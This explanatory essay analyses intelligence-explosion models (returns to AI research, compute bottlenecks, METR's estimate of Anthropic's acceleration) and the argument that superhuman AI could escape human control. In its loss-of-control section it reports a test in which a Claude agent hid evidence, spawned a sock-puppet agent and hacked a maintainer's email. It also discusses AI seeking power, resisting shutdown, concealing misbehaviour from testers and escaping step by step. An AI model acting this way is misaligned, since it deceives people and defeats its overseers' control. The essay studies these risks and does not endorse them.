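The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". This is a pure threshold claim because it gives no date and assumes nothing about the speed of progress before the threshold.

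*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's "unquestionably", because further improvements may get harder to find. If the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the last, the total gain never reaches 20 units. The modern version of the argument therefore replaces Good's threshold with a rate of return, which measures how much improvement a given amount of research produces.

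### The condition on r

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for algorithms:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

A is still software efficiency, but E is now research labour instead of compute for experiments. As before, λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

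Suppose that efficiency doubles. The bottom of the fraction rises by a factor of 2^β, so if the same people go on doing the research, progress slows. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, doubling the efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. E then doubles too, the top rises by 2^λ, and the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if

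r = λ/β > 1

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research input doubles once. If r is greater than 1, the larger AI workforce more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, but if r is less than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

When β is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the total time is the same geometric sum as for the superexponential curve. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

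| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 20 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 23 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 35 | 43 |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 52 | 88 |
| 1 | equal | 60 | 120 |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 70 | 170 |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 121 | 605 |

With r at 1.2, the curve is hyperbolic and becomes infinite after 46 months. With r at 1, it is an ordinary exponential, and with r at 0.8, doublings 11 through 20 take 40 years. But the length of the second doubling differs by less than two weeks between r = 0.95 and r = 1.05, so nobody could tell from the first year of automated research whether r is above or below 1.

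The starting speed also matters. If automated researchers cut the time for the first doubling from six months to one month, efficiency doubles seven times in the first year even with r at 0.8. Progress slows throughout that year but stays much faster than anyone is used to. A short burst of fast progress can therefore happen without r above 1, although lasting acceleration requires it.

That first jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, while an AI uses about 500,000 to do a day of a human researcher's work. If future expert-level AIs need no more compute to run than current ones, OpenAI's hardware could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

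### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's efficiency has grown with how fast its research input has grown. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, so r could be above 1. Davidson and Houlden then modelled the size of the explosion in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Their main inputs are r, the initial speed-up from automated researchers, and the distance to the limits of software. They give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. Both papers rely heavily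 on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024, so they are not independent evidence about r.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates in 2025. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two include values below 1. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as now.

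Their 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Davidson and Eth, and they acknowledge that the data are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. If researchers in neighbouring fields contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently it runs them, and r might differ for that.

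Most estimates also leave out training after the initial stage and better tools for AI agents. Including them would raise r. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of threefold annual progress for initial training and tenfold for everything together. Tenfold progress is 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so using that figure could roughly double r. But compute grew rapidly during the years that the data cover, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from more compute. Correcting for that would lower r.

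### Whether experiments need more hardware

In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers have to test their ideas on a fixed amount of hardware. Whether this stops the explosion depends on how large the experiments must be.

Suppose that labour and experiments contribute equally to research, so that the input is √(labour · experiments). If experiments can stay small, a company can run twice as many on the same chips each time software efficiency doubles. Labour and experiments then both double, and the condition remains r > 1. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. But if each experiment has to use a fixed share of the largest training run's compute, the number of experiments stays constant. Doubling the labour then raises the input by only a factor of √2, and r has to exceed 2. None of Ho and Whitfill's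 central estimates of r reaches 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the best attempt to settle this with data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute. Their two models gave conflicting answers. According to Chan and colleagues, the data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it.

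In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several individual inventions on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three that work in models of any size (layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) together had the same effect as 3.5 times the compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has the same effect as 10 to 50 times the compute, but only in large models. Josephson estimates that inventions that depend on scale in this way account for perhaps 99% of all past gains.

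Davidson objected that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs, and that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. That is true, but it supports Davidson's case, because an explosion would start with all the hardware those companies already own. Compute would block the explosion only if the benefits of the next big inventions appear only at scales too large to test on any existing cluster. We can't tell from Josephson's evidence whether that is the case, since nearly all the large gains in it come from the transformer and its derivatives.

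Training runs take time as well as compute, and Chan and colleagues note that the longest can take three months or more. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the sixth doubling already takes only three months. If no later doubling can take less time, growth becomes exponential rather than hyperbolic from that point. Ten doublings then take 38 months instead of 35, a small difference, but twenty take 68 instead of 43. Companies might avoid the limit by improving a model repeatedly after its initial training, though it's unclear how far that can go.

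### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

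METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

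Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and says the whole judgment is substantially uncertain.

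Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought a lower figure more likely than a higher one, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Whether the factor reached two matters because doubling the pace of research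 triggers an early warning in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The result surprised several well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more likely.

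### Why a faster pace doesn't settle r

Accelerating progress shows that research input has grown faster than ideas have become harder to find, but not that this would continue if hardware were fixed and humans stopped helping.

Suppose that AI suddenly takes over the research and cuts the doubling time from six months to three. With r at 0.8, progress slows from the first day but takes 20 months and five doublings to return to the old pace. Over the first 12 months, progress still averages 1.7 times the old pace. With r at 1 the average is 2.0, and with r at 1.2 it is 2.6. All three averages are inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The example is artificial because AI hasn't taken over all of the research, but a year's average is too crude to show whether r is above 1.

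Other things were growing too, including Anthropic's compute and the share of research that AI can do. Each can speed up progress for a while without creating a loop that sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point using a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. In its model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify themselves. Self-amplification can also start before any acceleration is visible. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and notes that people often say AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. If so, research could speed up until the easy improvements run out.

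Cotra calculates that software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, since compute also contributes to capability. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas then get harder to find more quickly, so the labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the increase needed at present is tenfold, close to the twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff report informally. If this is right, AI has already had to increase its contribution repeatedly just to keep the pace doubled, which supports the case for a strong feedback loop. But the increases could have come from automating more tasks, which can't continue once every task is automated.

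In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this loop. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, which implies a return of about 1 on all research inputs combined. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself only if those 4.5 points doubled research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. Since coding agents arrived, the actual gain has been around 9% per point, so 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half. They conclude that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

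That conclusion depends on the return on research, which is uncertain. If software improves tenfold a year, as the estimate for all stages of training suggests, the return is 2.1 and the necessary gain falls to about 7% per point, so the present 9% would be enough. But the return is lower if research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year. They may be, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of research compute it uses for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

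METR's assessment could have narrowed this range, since it examined possible bottlenecks from the inside. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR (2026), a two-author note on the economics paper, lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

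### A ceiling on software efficiency

Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, whatever its value now, because there is a limit to what software can do on a given chip. The argument depends on how much acceleration can happen before software reaches that limit.

A plain logistic curve corresponds to r = 1 with a ceiling. It never doubles faster than it does at the start, so it is dangerous only if automated research starts out very fast. For r above 1, one can add the same brake to the research equation:

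growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β) · (1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling on efficiency. With r at 1.2 and β at 1, the growth rate peaks when efficiency reaches a sixth of K. If K is N doublings above the starting efficiency, the peak growth rate is about 0.58 · 2^(N/5) times the initial rate. The table again assumes the first doubling takes about six months.

| Ceiling, in doublings above the start | Total gain in efficiency | Peak speed, compared with the start | Doublings in the fastest 12 months |
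| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32-fold | 1.2 times | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 2.3 times | 4 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 9 times | 11 |
| 30 | 1 billion-fold | 37 times | 20 |

If software efficiency can double only five more times before reaching a ceiling, the explosion disappears almost entirely. If it can double 20 more times, a million-fold gain, there is still a burst of about 2,000-fold in a year. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, so three years of AI progress at that rate are about ten doublings. Software alone could deliver those in 12 months only if the ceiling were at least 19 doublings away.

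Nobody knows how far AI software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden used the efficiency of human learning as one reference point and asked experts how far software might improve beyond the level of the brain. They call the resulting estimate especially speculative. Past progress gives only a weak lower bound on how much improvement is possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

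Different parts of the software may also have very different ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can improve at most twofold. The parts that AI can't improve can limit the total gain. If AI can speed up the processes that account for 90% of the computation but not the remaining 10%, the total gain is at most tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. Progress would speed up for a while, then stop until AI learned to improve the rest.

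AI progress might also accelerate in some abilities but not others. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and progress in them is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which these narrow skills improve rapidly while the broader ones that affect the economy do not. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it can't rule this out. An AI that is superhuman only at optimising code would be much less dangerous than one that is superhuman at everything, though it could still be dangerous in fields such as hacking.

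### If progress stalls first

The threshold here is AI that can do the research with little or no human help. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, and the share of research and development work it completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

If AI's share of research tasks stops at some fraction f and people do the rest, AI multiplies research labour by 1/(1 − f), as in Kwa's model. After that the loop is broken, because a better AI no longer adds labour. With enough compute for experiments, the total benefit is

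extra doublings of efficiency = r · log₂(1/(1 − f))

If r is 1.2, automation that stalls at 26% of tasks adds half a doubling, compared with four doublings at 90% and eight at 99%. So even a stall just short of full automation would produce a limited gain, not an explosion. It is hard to say how close AI is to full automation. Cotra's tenfold increase in research labour would correspond to automating 90% of tasks, much more than the 26% that AI does on its own, presumably because AI also speeds up work that people still direct.

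A temporary stall delays the explosion but may make it more abrupt. If the stock of AI hardware grew 2.5-fold a year during a three-year stall, companies could run about 16 times as many AI researchers when progress resumed and have about 16 times the compute for their experiments.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also co-wrote the paper with Besiroglu on explosive economic growth, so clearly doesn't dismiss rapid change in general. Erdil's estimates are hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's expectation of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, but they don't contradict the condition on r, which doesn't include a date.

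A late date could still weaken the argument, because software would be closer to its ceiling when the explosion began. If human-led research improves software threefold a year until 2040, software will have doubled about 20 times by then. That would leave almost no room for an explosion if the ceiling is 20 doublings above today's software. If the ceiling is 40 doublings above, about 20 would remain, as many as an explosion starting today would have under the lower ceiling, and the 2040 explosion would start with far more hardware.

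## The argument that superhuman AI would escape human control

An intelligence explosion is dangerous mainly because people might not be able to control the AI it produces. The argument that they would lose control is older than METR's trend line and doesn't depend on an explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the best-known early case. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) presented a much more pessimistic version to a general audience.

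### Which premises mention progress

The three versions share four steps:

1. Capability: people will build AI that can outmatch human institutions at work that brings power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Goals: some of this AI will have goals that its makers didn't intend.
3. Power: an AI that plans ahead has reason to gain power and resist shutdown, almost whatever its goals are.
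4. Irreversibility: if such an AI gains enough power, people won't be able to take it back.

Only the capability premise involves progress, and it requires just that AI eventually reaches a certain level. The premises about goals and power don't involve a progress curve. Irreversibility depends indirectly on the curve, because people get more chances to correct their mistakes if AI improves slowly.

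Bostrom supports the goals premise by arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Training doesn't reliably fix this, because it rewards the behaviour evaluators can see. Carlsmith notes that if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. The power premise rests on the fact that money, computing power and continued operation help with nearly any goal. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

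None of these writers' arguments depends on when superhuman AI arrives. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a deadline so that readers would expect to live to see the claims tested, and says the main arguments don't depend on it. They don't depend on a fast or discontinuous takeoff either. The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book puts superintelligence "years or decades" away. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's confident prediction is that if someone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default.

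Carlsmith's probabilities show that little of the disagreement is about progress. Carlsmith gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier premises are true. Their product is about 5%. Only the first premise concerns whether sufficiently capable AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070, and raising its probability to 100% would lift the total to about 8%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to over 10%, so at least one of the other probabilities must have gone up.

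A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a similar division. It calls the thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. Knowing the exact shape of the progress curve would not settle how hard alignment is.

Recent behaviour of AI systems bears on this argument. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an account of a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in the year. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

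The agent deceived people and took access nobody had given it because this helped with a task, which is fairly direct evidence for the power premise. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the testers had set the challenge and the agent may have wanted only to complete it. In the November debate that Patel hosted, an important disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil was how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

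Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how an AI will behave elsewhere if the AI can recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this awareness, including the AI's knowledge of whether it is in training or in use, as a precondition of the argument. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

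### A ceiling near human level

The capability premise fails only if progress hits a ceiling or permanently stalls below the dangerous level. On the other test curves, AI eventually reaches that level.

Reinforcement learning weakens one reason to expect a ceiling near human level. Language models start by imitating text that people wrote, and imitation alone gives little reason to expect results far beyond the best examples. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which doesn't have this limit where a computer can check the answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, so any ceiling at human level must lie outside mathematics.

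A ceiling on AI ability could still exist for work that nobody can check automatically. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and political strategy is probably even harder to practise with automatic grading. This is the best current evidence for a ceiling that would matter, though it is consistent with either a permanent limit or a lag of a year or two. Carlsmith adds that some abilities require slow trial and error in the real world. This requirement limits how fast AI improves more than how capable it can eventually become.

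The main argument against a ceiling just above human ability is that the human brain is nowhere near a physical limit. Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at most a few hundred metres a second, about a million times slower than light in an optical cable. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on 20 watts. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit for all possible minds were just above the best human, though these comparisons don't prove that faster hardware thinks better.

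A ceiling on AI ability at human level might still be too high to defeat the argument. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers. Millions of expert-level copies that share information easily would be a very large organisation, which matters because, as Carlsmith rightly notes, beating the best individual isn't the same as beating the best organisation with the best technology. A ceiling probably defeats the argument only if it leaves AI clearly worse than experts at some essential skill.

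The dangerous level may also rise over time. Whether an attempt to gain power succeeds depends on the opposition, and Carlsmith expects future defenders to have better tools, including AI of their own. Suppose AI is n doublings short of being able to defeat today's defences. If AI doubles every T months and the strength of the defences doubles every D months, AI catches up after

t = n / (1/T − 1/D)

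With n = 4 and defences that never improve, AI catches up in 14 months if its doubling time is 3.6 months, and in 28 months if it is 7. If defences double every 12 months, catching up takes 21 and 67 months respectively. The slower doubling time therefore doubles the wait when defences are fixed, but more than triples it when they improve. If AI's doubling time lengthens to 12 months, AI never catches up, even without a ceiling on its progress.

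A stall also helps more under this assumption. If AI stops improving for a year while defenders keep working, the fast crossing happens 17 months later instead of 12. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody measures defences in doublings. They also leave out the hardware that would accumulate during a stall.

### Christiano's three years

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a November 2026 lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

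Christiano gave figures for a shorter period in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode published a week later. He put the risk of a takeover within a year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He thought the chance of superintelligence within a year was perhaps one in three on the current path.

This argument is a mixed claim. Constantin reports that the mathematical results and METR's finding about Anthropic's pace had changed Christiano's view. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as naming the growing automation of AI research as the main short-term worry. Both reports are evidence about how soon superhuman AI will arrive. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

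A change in the progress curve can undermine the argument's predicted date, but it does not affect the version of the argument that gives no date. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles ten times in three years, from 40 hours to about 20 work-years. At 7 months, it doubles just over five times and reaches only about eight and a half months of work. If AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon between those two, a return to the older 7-month pace would be enough to delay the danger beyond Christiano's three years. A level that AI would have reached just before that deadline would take almost six years instead.

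If superhuman AI does not exist by November 2029, that would show only that progress was slower than Christiano feared, as with any mixed claim that misses its date. If it does exist by then and people still control it, that would be evidence against the undated argument, and strong evidence if they had controlled it for some time.

Forecasters who disagree about the date can also agree about much of what follows. In the debate on Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave 20%. Both thought either number was high enough to require a serious plan.

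### Warning time

The shape of the curve also affects how much time people have to react. Suppose AI is clearly dangerous at one level, so its failures alarm companies and governments, and two doublings later it is beyond control. The warning time is however long those two doublings take.

On the superexponential curve, it depends on how far away the danger is. If AI becomes clearly dangerous after n more doublings, the warning time is

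3.6 · 0.9ⁿ · (1 + 0.9) months

which shrinks as n grows. On a logistic curve, the warning time is longer the closer the ceiling is. The table uses an initial doubling time of 3.6 months except where it gives another.

| Curve | Warning time |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential | 7 months |
| Piecewise, after the doubling time has slowed to 7 months | 14 months |
| Superexponential, if AI is clearly dangerous now | 7 months |
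| Superexponential, if AI is clearly dangerous after ten more doublings | 2.4 months |
| Logistic, ceiling at twice the level beyond control | 10 months |
| Logistic, ceiling 10% above the level beyond control | 18 months |
| Logistic, ceiling between the two levels | unlimited |
| Exponential with a one-year stall between the two levels | 19 months |

The gap of two doublings is an assumption, and it affects the warning time as much as the doubling time does. The exponential gives less than two months of warning if the levels are half a doubling apart, and 18 months if they are five doublings apart. Automated research could shorten any of these times.

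Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what broke. With AI that could escape control, this works only until the first irreversible failure, so the warning time before that failure limits how many attempts developers get. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. At that rate, 7 months of warning would allow about three new models, and so perhaps three chances to change the training and check whether the problem is gone. With 14 months, developers would get five or six.

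Some problems take longer to fix than a new model takes to build. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks AI companies need months at least, and possibly six to 12, to secure their systems against theft. If they began on the day AI became clearly dangerous and needed six to 12 months, then on the fast exponential they would finish between one month before AI was beyond control and five months after. With a 7-month doubling time, they would finish two to eight months before that point, so slower progress changes the outcome here and not just its date.

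More time doesn't guarantee that people will fix the problem, though. Carlsmith gives three reasons why early failures, or warning shots, may not be enough. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems can predict which misbehaviour people will catch, so visible failures may become rarer even if the problem remains. And some developers will continue because they see less risk or want the profit. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions are still a problem.

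Carlsmith nevertheless thinks correction might well succeed, especially if capabilities grow gradually. A serious accident could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. According to Gibbs, Christiano worries that a capable AI could confuse this response. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI, the government or the technology companies.

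All the finite warning times in the table are months or years long. In Bostrom's definitions, quoted by the research project AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On the superexponential curve, the time horizon has to double about 40 more times before two doublings take only three days, and by then it would be billions of work-years. A takeoff measured in days therefore requires either a sudden jump or much stronger acceleration than any of these test curves has.

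### Would the change be sudden?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued against a sudden jump. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build one that is almost as powerful. That AI would already transform the economy and military power. Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

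Yudkowsky went through the essay in 2021 and accepted that weaker versions would come first, but denied that their effects would be nearly as large. Chimpanzee brains are almost the same as human brains by evolutionary standards, but chimpanzees don't have a tenth of our impact. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it is certain of hiding everything before it acts. He also expected regulation to keep early AI from changing the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't help if approval takes months. World output might therefore stay on trend right up until people lost control.

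Christiano's test can classify even steady AI progress as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else, and notes that AI may hardly affect total output until just before it dominates. If everything else grows 3% a year and the AI part grows more than about 3.2-fold a year, the first one-year doubling of output begins before any four-year doubling is complete, even though neither part jumps. The same is true of Christiano's recent forecast. World output last took 19 years to double, so if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and doubles output within the following year, the takeoff is fast by his definition.

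Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as someone who has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff but now fears irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These views are compatible because progress can follow a smooth curve and still be fast.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) provides some historical evidence on how often technology jumps. It covers 38 trends from about 21 fields. It counts a discontinuity when a single step brought at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and calls it large if the step brought at least a hundred.

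| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Trends with at least one discontinuity | 20 of 38 |
| Trends with a large one | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a large one that clearly broke from the past trend | 12 of 38 |
| All discontinuities | 88 |
| Events that caused a large, clear break | 10 |

The 12 trends are 32% of the total, but the researchers treat this as a loose upper bound because they chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met the stricter standard, as its author supposes, the share would be 8%. AI Impacts checked two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around the time of AlexNet, and found no jump of even ten years' progress in either.

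Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the assumed curve. AI Impacts found 17 discontinuities in two measures of British warship size when it extrapolated past data linearly or exponentially, but none when it used a hyperbola. An observer who expects AI to improve exponentially could likewise mistake superexponential growth for a series of jumps.

Some of the ten large breaks support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The record then jumped to reflect all the accumulated progress in speed. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks someone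 who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted it.

An AI's abilities to hide, hack and persuade could grow steadily without allowing a takeover until together they were good enough. Christiano would then be right that the abilities grow gradually, and Yudkowsky would be right that the consequences arrive suddenly. People could still get a warning, but only by measuring the separate abilities, because there would be no earlier takeovers to learn from.

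### Sudden abilities and how tests score them

Language models once seemed to show sudden jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP scored close to zero, and larger ones did far better.

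Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer needs L steps, the probability of a fully correct answer is

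p^L

If an answer takes 20 steps, a model that gets 80% of steps right gets 1% of answers right. At 90% it gets 12%, and at 99% it gets 82%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong characters in arithmetic answers rather than whole answers right, the sudden jump became steady improvement.

Later work suggests that this explains many of the jumps but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until the models' predictions reached a certain quality, then began to climb, even with metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even when the underlying improvement is smooth, because the scores depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong answer.

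The all-or-nothing score may be the right one for loss of control, because an AI that tries to escape has to find a way out, copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid detection throughout, and one mistake could end the attempt. If an escape takes 20 steps, improving the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of escaping from 12% to 82%. Testers could predict this jump by scoring each step separately, but they might miss it if they wait for failed escapes, because an AI that can estimate its own chances has little reason to try at 12%.

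## Misuse of AI capabilities that already exist

The misuse argument depends less on future progress than any of the others, because people who want to do harm can use existing AI to break into computer systems or perhaps to make biological weapons. Loss of control, by contrast, requires AI that doesn't exist yet. In its simplest form, the misuse argument is a threshold claim, and AI has already passed the threshold. A stall in progress can't undo that, but it does affect whether the danger then grows or fades.

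### What was new in Claude Mythos Preview

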